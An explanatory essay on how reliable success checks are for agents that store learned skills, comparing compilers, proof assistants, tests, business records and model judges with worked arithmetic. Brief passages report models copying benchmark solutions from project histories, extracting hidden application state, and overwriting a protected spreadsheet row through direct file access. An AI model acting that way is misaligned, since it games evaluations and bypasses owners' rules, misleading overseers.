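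Tan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o judged actions more accurately from low-resolution frames than from high-resolution ones. They suspect that too much detail distracted it from what had changed between frames. Unlike the model that described the scene in CaP-X's robot tests, VoyagerVision's judge received an image from after the build but none from before.

Results from SIMA 2 suggest that control was a large part of the problem for ordinary models. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and the stronger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2, which the SIMA Team built from Flash-Lite, came close to human performance on such tasks. The training probably also improved its perception of these games, so better control doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, a model's ability to describe a scene or solve mathematics problems was a poor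 guide to whether it could play.

A control error can also lead to a wrong judgement. In AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Gemini tried to drag a block without the mouse pointer on it. When the block didn't move, Gemini decided the game was broken and gave up. Instructions to assume that it had made a mistake helped for a while.

Such misjudgements do more damage when an agent saves them. In one of qingze's early Pokémon runs, a smaller model wrote in its notes that movement failed in every direction. The harness returned those notes with every new screenshot, and the model kept acting on them for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. The instructions now tell models to treat their notes as guesses and test them again. With these instructions, Fable 5 noted that the player can cross ledges only downwards, and it stopped walking into them.

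## Which real domains offer comparable actions and checks?

Programming and formal mathematics offer the actions and checks most like those Voyager has in Minecraft, and formal mathematics has an even better success check. Business software records exactly what an agent did, but usually not what it should have done. Websites, robots and office work offer fewer ready-made actions and checks, so researchers who test agents there write most of the checks themselves, one task at a time.

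### Six conditions

Voyager's Minecraft environment met six conditions, though two held only for the tasks its designers allowed. It had a rich action interface and an exact readout of the game state. The success check tested whether the agent had achieved its goal, such as having three logs, and not only whether its code ran without errors. The agent could use this check on every attempt during learning, even for tasks it had just invented. Finally, mistakes were easy to undo.

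The table rates eight real domains on the same conditions. The first column names the usual check where it isn't obvious from the domain. The ratings are rough judgements, and a particular company or laboratory could do better or worse.

| Domain and usual check | Rich actions | Exact readout | Check covers the goal | Usable while learning | Covers self-proposed tasks | Cheap to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
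| Voyager's Minecraft | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| Compilers and type checkers | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Unit tests | yes | yes | partly | partly | no | yes |
| Proof assistants | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Business software, saved records | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Form validators | partly | partly | no | yes | yes | partly |
| Ordinary websites, confirmation pages | partly | partly | no | partly | partly | no |
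| Physical robots, cameras and sensors | partly | no | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Office work, human review | partly | partly | partly | no | yes | partly |

### Compilers, type checkers and proof assistants

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as a name where the program needs a number. Both work on any program, including one an agent has just written, and their error messages usually point to the faulty line. Programs are text files, so version-control software can restore an earlier version after a mistake.

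What these tools can't judge is whether the program does the right thing. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, includes a hotel receipt for four nights at $461.50, plus a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The total is $2,353.99. Suppose an agent writes this function to add up such receipts:

```
function stay_total(nights, rate, fee, tax):
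    return nights * rate - fee + tax
```

The minus sign should be a plus. The function still compiles, and a type checker reports no error, because subtracting one amount of money from another also gives an amount of money. For this receipt it returns $1,832.77. Passing these checks proves that the program obeys the language's rules, which in stricter languages also rules out some kinds of crash. Storing every skill that passes would be an even weaker rule than the one Wang and colleagues gave AutoGPT, since a program can compile without ever having run.

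Proof assistants, such as Lean, check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. After each step, the software displays what remains to be proved, so an agent can try a step, read the result and undo the step if necessary. Once the proof assistant accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a bug. This is much stronger than testing examples, because a theorem can cover infinitely many cases. For example, someone could state as a theorem that stay_total always returns the sum of the room charge, fee and tax. No valid proof would exist for the version with the minus sign.

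Lean's checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, 3 - 5 equals 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and dividing by zero also gives 0. An author who forgets these conventions may write a statement that is far easier to prove than the intended one. The checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is useful, so an agent that chooses its own theorems to prove could fill its library with true but useless ones.

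Even so, this is the only domain in the table where a nearly complete check exists before anyone has thought of the task. To use the check, someone has to state the task formally, which is practical in mathematics and some kinds of programming but rarely elsewhere.

### Unit tests and the SWE-bench audits

A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. If a test gives stay_total the figures from the hotel receipt and expects $2,353.99, it catches the minus sign. But in a test with one night at $100, no fee and $10 in tax, the faulty function returns the expected $110 and passes. A pass therefore proves only that the code is right for the tested inputs. The code may still fail on other inputs or miss untested requirements.

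Tests can also reject good code. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests of the new behaviour and regression tests, which check that existing features still work. In ordinary work, a project's regression tests are often there when an agent starts. But SWE-bench took the tests of the new behaviour from the change that solved the problem, so an agent facing a new problem wouldn't have them.

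In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many faults survived. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

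| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The problem description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails with an import error. In another, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three, because the original programmers fixed all three together.

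OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, where tests that reject good code would be most common, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 problems. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set if all the others were sound. This selection also made the audit less likely to find tests that were too easy to pass.

OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The estimate lies between the results of two reviews. Software agents supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers identified 249 (34.1%).

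Some of these tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Such tests harm a skill library more than the strict ones do, because they let in skills that don't work.

Adding more tests is of limited help, because correct programs can fail them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that had passed the tests used to reward a model in training but failed extra tests. In one group of 2,821, the share that the researchers counted as truly wrong fell from about 69% to 48% as they refined their rules. In many of the other cases, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or run into a resource limit.

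A pass also doesn't prove that the model worked out the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to release notes that named a parameter required by the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The source of a solution matters a great deal for measuring a model's ability, but less for deciding whether to store a program, since a copied program that works is still useful.

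### One expense claim, two checks

Business software usually stores each order, claim or support request as a record with named fields. Such a record can be as exact as a Minecraft inventory. In *WorkArena*, Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for work such as IT support. When an agent filled in a form, their software checked the result by querying the database for the new record and comparing its values with the expected ones.

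Business software also has form validators, which check an entry before saving it. For example, users can't set the status of a ServiceNow incident form to "Resolved" without filling in the resolution notes. Validators work for anyone who uses the form, including an agent practising on its own tasks, but they mostly check whether an entry is complete and in the right format.

The hotel receipt shows why this isn't enough. Suppose an employer repays the full cost of a stay, and an agent has to file the claim. The receipt shows the room charge of $1,846.00 on a line of its own, above the fee, the taxes and the total. The agent mistakes the room charge for the total and enters it in the form. The two checks would then run like this:

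```
Form validator
    amount is a positive number with two decimals     pass
    currency is on the list                           pass
    date is not in the future                         pass
    a receipt is attached                             pass

Comparison with the saved record
    intended amount = 2353.99
    saved amount    = amount in the new claim         1846.00
    saved amount equals intended amount               fail
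```

The form accepts the claim, and the employee is $507.99 short. An agent that used the form's acceptance as its success check would store the faulty program and underclaim on every later hotel stay with a separate fee or tax line. If it used the comparison instead, it would try again.

Writing the query takes a few minutes. Filling in the line that gives the intended amount is harder, because an employee has to read the receipt correctly first, and that is already much of the agent's job. A researcher building a benchmark can do this once and then test many agents, but for each new claim someone would have to read the receipt before the agent's work could be checked.

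If the employee paid by card, a program could partly solve this problem by comparing the claim with the bank's record of the charge. This would catch the mistake without anyone working out the right answer beforehand, and a company could write the program once for all claims. But it would wrongly reject a claim where the employee added a private night at their own expense, and it couldn't check a cash payment. Independent records like the bank's are probably the closest thing in business to Minecraft's inventory, though somebody still has to find them and connect them to the program.

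One task in *OSWorld 2.0* requires an agent to claim expenses for two trips using emails, bank records and a policy document. In one run, the agent worked for 493 steps, and the expense portal accepted its report. The benchmark's own check gave the report 0.76 out of 1 because the agent had got a location detail for the daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments, errors that the portal's validator did not detect.

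Comparing saved records can miss errors too, because it proves only that the compared fields hold the intended values. Other fields could be wrong, or the agent could have changed something else. For example, if it had filed the correct claim twice, a query that looks for one correct record would still pass.

*τ-bench* (2024) compares the whole final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In one of its tasks, a customer wants to return an item from a delivered order. The agent may look up any information, but it passes only if it makes a single change to the database, which must return the right item from the right order and refund the right credit card. Its messages must also contain two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

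Even then, a correct final state doesn't show that the agent worked efficiently or treated the customer well. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that the benchmark can also score these qualities, but that most of its tasks leave them out of the main result.

Business software can offer a check for some tasks that an agent sets itself. An agent with read access to the database could decide to create an incident with a certain title and priority, do it through the forms, and query the database to see whether the record matches. It can make this comparison because it chose the intended values, as Voyager did when it set itself the goal of collecting three logs. This would teach the agent to operate the software, but not to find the right amount on a receipt, because there it has to work out the intended value.

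Such practice also needs a copy of the system where mistakes don't matter. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that even WorkArena, which runs on free developer copies of ServiceNow, has no reliable way to restore an earlier state. In a live system, a clerk may be able to cancel a wrong claim, but only before the employer pays it.

### Who wrote the benchmark checks

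Compilers, proof assistants and form validators exist because people need them for ordinary work, so an agent can use them on tasks that nobody prepared. The comparison with a known correct record, however, usually exists only because researchers wrote it for a benchmark.

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Annotators explored the copies and wrote 241 task templates, which they filled in to make 812 tasks. Checking each task required either a correct answer or a program that examines the site's data and pages. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld has nine simulated applications, such as Gmail and Spotify, and its creators wrote by hand the conditions that the final database must satisfy. The table compares five such benchmarks.

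| Benchmark | Tasks | What the check compares | What people prepared for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | The answer, or the site's data and pages, with the expected result | An answer or a checking program for each task |
| WorkArena | 33 | Mostly saved records, page contents or answers with expected values | A validator and a complete worked solution for each task |
| AppWorld | 750 | The final database with a list of conditions | Several hand-written conditions for each task |
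| τ-bench | 165 | The final database with the correct one | The correct sequence of changes for each task |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | The final state of files and applications with about 27 checkpoints per task | Checkpoints, tests of the checkpoints, and trial runs |

WorkArena's 33 tasks produce 19,912 different instances, because its software fills templates with prepared values. The instruction tells the agent exactly what to enter, so the check can use the same values. *MUA-RL* (2025) notes that τ-bench's task writers had to word each instruction so that only one outcome would be correct. Real customers don't word their requests this way, and a request like "send back whatever doesn't fit" has no single correct database to compare with.

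The effort is greatest for long tasks. For OSWorld 2.0, trained annotators learned each field from tutorials and documentation, then wrote the task, its files and its checks. A coding agent generated tests for the scoring program, and two more people completed the task. Several strong models then attempted it, to expose solutions the annotators hadn't expected. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. At that rate, having two people complete each of the 108 tasks would take about 350 hours of work in total.

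This work aimed to fix checks that passed wrong answers and checks that failed correct ones. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route but its check looked only at the places along the way, an agent that submitted a driving route would pass. Some checks remained imperfect afterwards. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate for a visa application showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000. It asked for a new certificate and submitted the application correctly, but lost marks because the checker compared equivalent values incorrectly.

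The team used a model judge with a list of yes-or-no questions for results that no program could judge, such as whether an email suits its context. These judgements make up 11.53% of the total score. In a test of four models on 20 tasks, the best agreed with human labels on 98.5% of the checkpoints and the weakest on 93.0%. Agreement was high, but people had written the questions for each task and tested them on correct and incorrect outcomes, and an agent that has just invented a task has no such list.

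Other audits allow a rough comparison between types of check. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 15.3% of cases the verdict was wrong, either because the check had rejected a good result or because nobody could have completed the task. The share was lowest for checks on saved business records:

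| Benchmark | Main evidence used by its check | Good results rejected | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Saved records and fields | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| VisualWebArena | Images, answers and page contents | 3 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| OSWorld (original) | Final state of files and applications | 8 of 57 | 2 of 57 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 5 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
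| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the live web | 0 of 23 | 5 of 23 |

One of the impossible tasks was to report a battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. In a WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 cases, which supports the idea that records are better evidence than wording, but with so few cases the true share of wrong verdicts could be above 10%. Because Dong and colleagues examined only failures, their figures don't measure how often these checks accept bad results.

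Checks based on wording can accept wrong answers. One of WebArena's scoring rules accepts any answer that contains the expected words, so an agent asked for the cheapest chair could pass by listing every chair in the shop. *Surfer 2* (2025) changed the scoring partly to prevent this.

Even a verdict from a coded check can therefore need checking. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a model-based verifier that accepted 28 attempts that OSWorld's official check had rejected. An audit found that about 18 of these were probably successes. A model judged the attempts in the audit, so the count is less certain than one from human reviewers would be.

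When people do review such cases, they tend to trust the software's records most. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) ranks the state of the environment first, followed by before-and-after screenshots, the results of the actions and the final answer. The agent's own notes rank last and can never override the other evidence.

### Ordinary websites

An agent on a website that it doesn't own can click, type, and read the page's code in its browser. That code is exact, but it covers only what the page contains, and it can be very long. Drouin and colleagues found that a single ServiceNow page could take 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

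The usual check on a website is a confirmation page. "Thank you for your order" proves that the shop accepted an order, but not that it was for the right shoes in the right size. An order history would give better evidence, though the agent would still need to know what the customer wanted. If the task is to find the cheapest flight, the site gives no confirmation, because searching doesn't change any record.

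Live websites also change and use defenses against automated software. Zhou and colleagues built their own copies of websites partly to avoid changing content and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Such problems can be common, as the five impossible AssistantBench tasks show. The causes included broken search engines and CAPTCHAs. These failures can mislead an agent that learns from its mistakes, because a correct program can fail when a site blocks it.

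In real domains, an agent often can't undo its mistakes. WebArena's scripts can reset its copies of a shop and a forum, but on real sites, people may read a post before the agent deletes it, and a shop may ship an order before the agent cancels it.

### Robots and office work

Robots have ready-made actions only where engineers have built them, as the CaP-X experiments showed. Success is also hard to judge. A force sensor in the gripper can show that the robot is holding something, but not that it is holding a particular object, such as a red cube. A camera can identify the cube, but it can make mistakes or have its view blocked. A simulator provides exact positions and can be reset, so an agent can practise there with a coded check, but a program that passes in simulation may not work on a real table. On a real table, a person may also have to put the objects back after every attempt.

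In open-ended office work, such as writing a report or planning an event, usually only a person's opinion can cover most of the goal. Software can check matters of form, such as whether a document opens, has the right headings and contains no spelling mistakes. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, domain experts therefore write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole, an approach OpenAI calls resource-intensive.

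A reviewer's approval shows that a knowledgeable person found the work acceptable, but not that every figure is correct, since reviewers rarely repeat the whole job. Unlike most coded checks, reviewers can judge tasks that nobody prepared for, but they are too slow for a learning loop. Voyager's main runs allowed up to 160 verdicts each. At ten minutes per verdict, a reviewer would need about 27 hours per run.

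Office tasks can also have harmful effects that no one thinks to check for. In OSWorld 2.0, agents told to upload a project to a code-hosting site sometimes included a file containing a secret access key. The benchmark used fake keys and had a separate safety check for them. Deleting the file afterwards wouldn't make a real key safe again, because someone could already have copied it.

### "Real software has APIs too"

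Real software also offers powerful functions, which is a good defense of Voyager's primitives. In τ-bench, a single call returns items from an order, while a person using a website would have to find the order, select the items and choose a refund method. If a shop gives its agents that function, a test can fairly include it. Such functions also don't make every task trivial. AppWorld tasks need an average of 9.8 calls, combined in programs of about 50 lines.

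The reply holds when the agent will have the same functions in deployment as it had in the test, which depends heavily on who owns the software. *SkillWeaver* (2025) explains that researchers could give agents official APIs for the WebArena sites because they ran the sites themselves and had the source code and administrator access. A customer of a real shop has neither. Drouin and colleagues also argue that API-based assistants aren't available everywhere and are harder for users to inspect than ones that work through the visible interface.

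The reply also doesn't justify every use of hidden information. Voyager's mineBlock could find ore behind solid rock, and an agent on a computer can do something similar by reading an application's internal data. OSWorld 2.0 reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 extracted hidden application state in about 14% of their runs, and treats this as a safety problem. An official API with proper permissions is different, because its owner has decided what the agent may see and do.

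Direct access can also bypass rules that the normal interface would enforce or at least make visible. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 worked mostly through code, APIs and files. When it had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet, it edited the underlying file and overwrote a protected row.

The main problem with this reply is that it addresses actions but not checking. An API can file a claim and read it back exactly, which meets two of the six conditions. But a successful response proves only that the server accepted the request. If the agent had sent the hotel claim through an API, the expense system would probably have accepted $1,846.00, as the form did.

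## How much does a skill library lose as its check gets less reliable?

A skill library can lose most of its usefulness even when its check looks fairly good. If 30% of an agent's attempts succeed and its check passes one failed attempt in five, about a third of the skills it stores will be broken. A task that needs five stored skills will then fail about six times out of seven. Testing the accepted skills again can reduce the share of broken ones, but retrying each task until an attempt passes doesn't.

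Voyager found 73% fewer items without its judge. That experiment removed the judge rather than making it less accurate, so an estimate of the loss from a less accurate judge has to come from arithmetic and from studies of other systems.

### How many stored skills work

The calculation needs three numbers:

```
p = chance that an attempt succeeds
s = chance that the check passes a successful attempt
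f = chance that the check passes a failed attempt
```

A perfect check has s = 1 and f = 0. False rejections lower s, and false acceptances raise f.

With p = 0.3, a thousand attempts produce 300 successes and 700 failures. If s = 0.95, the check passes 285 of the successes. If f = 0.20, it also passes 140 of the failures. The library then holds 425 skills, and 285 of them, or 67%, work. In general:

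share of stored skills that work = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps p at 0.3 and s at 0.95, and shows the result of 1,000 attempts.

| Failed attempts that pass (f) | Working skills stored | Broken skills stored | Share that work | Chance that five skills all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 285 | 14 | 95% | 79% |
| 20% | 285 | 140 | 67% | 14% |
| 40% | 285 | 280 | 50% | 3% |

The library in the last row has almost twice as many skills as the one in the first row, but no more working skills. A worse check also makes a library grow faster, so fast growth is poor evidence that an agent is learning.

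The last column is the share raised to the fifth power. It assumes that the agent picks skills at random, that they fail independently, and that one broken skill makes the whole task fail. Voyager was less fragile than this, since GPT-4 had four rounds per task and could write new code to replace a skill that failed. The formula also assumes that a successful attempt always yields a working skill, but Voyager's cobbled deepslate program suggests that this is too optimistic.

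### Harder tasks and shared mistakes

An agent that moves from logs to diamonds will usually fail more often. Even if the check stays the same, more of what it passes will then be broken, because it has more failures to let through. This table shows the share of stored skills that work, again with s = 0.95:

| Attempts that succeed (p) | f = 2% | f = 20% | f = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 88% | 78% |
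| 30% | 95% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 84% | 35% | 21% |

A check that is good enough for easy tasks may be much too weak for hard ones. Researchers who test a check on an agent's early tasks could easily overestimate how good the agent's later skills are.

The formula treats f as a single number, but a check rarely misses all mistakes equally often. When a model writes both a program and its test, a misunderstanding that affects both will pass every time, so f is 1 for that mistake, however well the test catches others. The loss depends on how often the check misses the mistakes this particular agent makes, which trying the check on mistakes from another source may not reveal.

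Skills can also fail together. If one misunderstanding about furnaces breaks every smelting skill, tasks that need smelting will almost certainly fail, and other tasks are more likely to succeed than the table suggests. With 67% of skills working, the chance that all five work could be from 14%, if they fail independently, to 67%, if they always fail together.

### Why retrying doesn't remove false acceptances

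Retrying until an attempt passes, as Voyager did, fills the library faster. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 tasks, with p = 0.3, s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt:

| Attempts allowed per task | Working skills stored | Broken skills stored | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 140 | 67% |
| up to 4 | 597 | 293 | 67% |

Retries don't change the share of accepted programs that work, because a rejection only sends the agent back to try again. An accepted program still works with probability ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the chance that an attempt works, s is the chance that the check accepts a working program, and f is the chance that it accepts a broken one. Critiques between rounds can increase the share by raising p, but they can't correct a falsely accepted program because acceptance ends the loop.

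The share gets worse with real tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of unit tests. The researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and ran the accepted programs through much larger sets of tests to see which were correct. In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also dropped the decimal part of each number, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

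Easy problems usually pass within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly at hard problems, where p is low. Stroebl and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 58% of HumanEval problems were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest were hard, with 13% correct. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those estimates imply the following:

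| Attempt on which the program passes | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 58% |
| Third | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% |

Over all four attempts, 74% of the accepted programs would be correct, down from 84% with a single attempt. This suggests treating a program in a skill library with more suspicion if it passed on the fourth attempt than if it passed on the first.

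For the same reason, retries can only go so far in making up for a weak model. If only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model gets 85% right on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up however often it tries. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o. They also tested the effect of penalizing wrong programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

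The results got worse at very different rates for different models, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The models are also old now, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models if the check sometimes passes a wrong answer.

### Good skills that the check throws away

A strict check can be worth the good skills it discards. Compare it with a lenient one over 1,000 attempts, with p = 0.3:

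| Check | Working skills stored | Working skills discarded | Broken skills stored | Chance that five skills all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (s = 95%, f = 20%) | 285 | 15 | 140 | 14% |
| Strict (s = 50%, f = 2%) | 150 | 150 | 14 | 64% |

The strict check rejects half of the good skills but produces a far more dependable library. With twice as many attempts, it would store 300 working skills and 28 broken ones. Doubling the attempts is worthwhile in Minecraft, where they are easy to repeat, but not for a robot that needs a person to reset the table each time.

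Rejecting more working skills makes the library less reliable if the check still accepts failing skills at the same rate. When the check accepts 20% of failing skills, lowering the share of working skills it accepts from 95% to 50% reduces the share of the library that works from 67% to 52%. A check that rejects nearly everything leaves the agent with almost no library, which is in effect what happened when GPT-4 judged some of its own answers.

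### Early models as their own judges

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's own judgement with exact checking programs as checks on its answers. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four types. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must have different colours. In Blocksworld, the player stacks blocks in a required order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words disguised. When a check rejected an answer, GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times.

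| Problem | One answer, no check | GPT-4 as judge | Exact checker that reports only right or wrong | Exact checker, same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

With an exact checker, GPT-4 improved on every type of problem, even when it received only the original prompt again, without being told that its last answer was wrong. Retrying works well when the check never passes a wrong answer. When GPT-4 judged its own answers, it did worse on three of the four types than if it had kept its first answer.

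Stechly and colleagues also measured both kinds of error, so their figures can go directly into the formula. In the last column, p comes from GPT-4's success rate with a single answer.

| Problem | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Correct answers rejected (1 − s) | Implied share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 29% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 11% |
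| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 75% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 19% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted only 6.5% of wrong answers, which sounds strict. But it accepted even fewer of the correct ones, so its approval was worthless. The Game of 24 shows what a low p does: the judge was right 87% of the time, yet fewer than a third of the answers it accepted would be correct. (The Mystery Blocksworld figure rests on just five accepted answers.)

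An earlier study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap on ordinary questions. Models answered each question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process at the first correct answer, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide whether to keep an answer, its score fell to 89.0% after two rounds. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it. The gain with the key is inflated here, because ruling out a wrong choice leaves fewer options.

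Tests that a model writes for its own code fall between these two arrangements, because the model chooses the expected results but the computer runs the program. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which describes one of the agents that Voyager beat, used such tests for programming. GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each problem and submitted its program if they all passed. Otherwise, it reflected on the failure and tried again.

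| Problems, in Python | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Passing programs that were wrong | Failing programs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |

The method improved results on HumanEval, where its tests accepted few wrong programs, but worsened them on MBPP, where the tests accepted more. At these error rates, the chance that five accepted programs all work is about 93% on HumanEval and 41% on MBPP. False rejections were common on both benchmarks, but Shinn and colleagues consider them less serious because the agent can notice a faulty test and keep its program.

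The 16.3% is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, not f. GPT-4 wrote few wrong programs, so if the figures describe its first attempts, the tests must have passed roughly two thirds of the wrong MBPP programs. Tests that poor would fill a library mostly with broken skills on harder tasks where only 30% of attempts succeed.

Shinn and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful changes. With tests but no reflection, it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. The drop and the gain are only four problems each, but the pattern matches the other studies.

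### Newer models as judges

Models have improved a great deal since then and now seem much less likely to reject correct answers, but they still accept many wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports how often a critic model agreed with another model's answers to ARC puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The last column shows how the same error rates would affect a skill library with p = 0.3.

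| Models in the pairing | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of stored skills that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 75 | 10 of 45 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 of 72 | 24 of 47 | 45% |

In 89% to 100% of the false acceptances on these puzzles, the judge adopted the other model's mistaken rule and repeated its worked examples without testing the rule on the new grid. On coding problems, 35% to 70% of false acceptances happened when the judge ran only the test cases that the debating models had supplied. A judge that sees only the final result, as Voyager's did, can't copy the program's reasoning, which is a good reason to keep that reasoning out of the judge's prompt.

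Better models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems, including their own. All three found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model, than in those by the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, while GPT-5 was more reliable on its own. If an agent's model improves and its judge doesn't, p will rise, but f may also rise and cancel part of the gain.

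*When Verification Fails* (2026) suggests that these errors occur partly because models tend to check the most noticeable conditions and may then accept an answer that breaks another. For example, a judge could confirm that an expense claim has the right amount and date but miss that it names the wrong employee. When models had to check the conditions more strictly, their reasons for rejecting answers were also correct more often.

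None of these studies repeats the 2023 tests on the same problems, so they can't show exactly how much the gap between models and exact checkers has narrowed. But the remaining errors are mostly false acceptances, which are worse for a skill library than false rejections.

### Testing skills again

A second test can remove many of the broken skills that passed the first. If the agent tries each skill in the library of 285 working and 140 broken ones on a new task, with the same check (s = 0.95, f = 0.20), about 271 working skills and 28 broken ones would pass again. The share that work rises from 67% to 91%, and the chance that five skills all work rises from 14% to 61%. Unlike a retry, which gives the agent another chance to pass once, a second test requires each skill to pass twice. It works only if the check's second mistake is independent of its first, which is not the case for a judge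 that always accepts rotten flesh as proof of a dead zombie.

Shang and Yang (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents*, built an agent that tests each skill before storing it by attempting the same tasks with and without the skill and comparing the results. To be accepted, a skill must pass three stages totaling 62 tasks, or 124 runs. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, this method raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 40.5% to 47.4%, a gain of 6.9 percentage points. When the researchers randomly reversed 20% of the success and failure labels during learning, the gain was 7.1 points.

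Random errors do little harm here because they affect both sides of the comparison. If a skill raises the true success rate from 40% to 60%, labels with 20% of the verdicts reversed will show a rise from 44% to 56%. The measured gain is smaller but still positive, and enough runs will reveal it. A judge that consistently makes the same mistake is more dangerous, because a skill that exploits the mistake will look better in every comparison. Running each skill 124 times is practical in a simulation but not with real expense claims.

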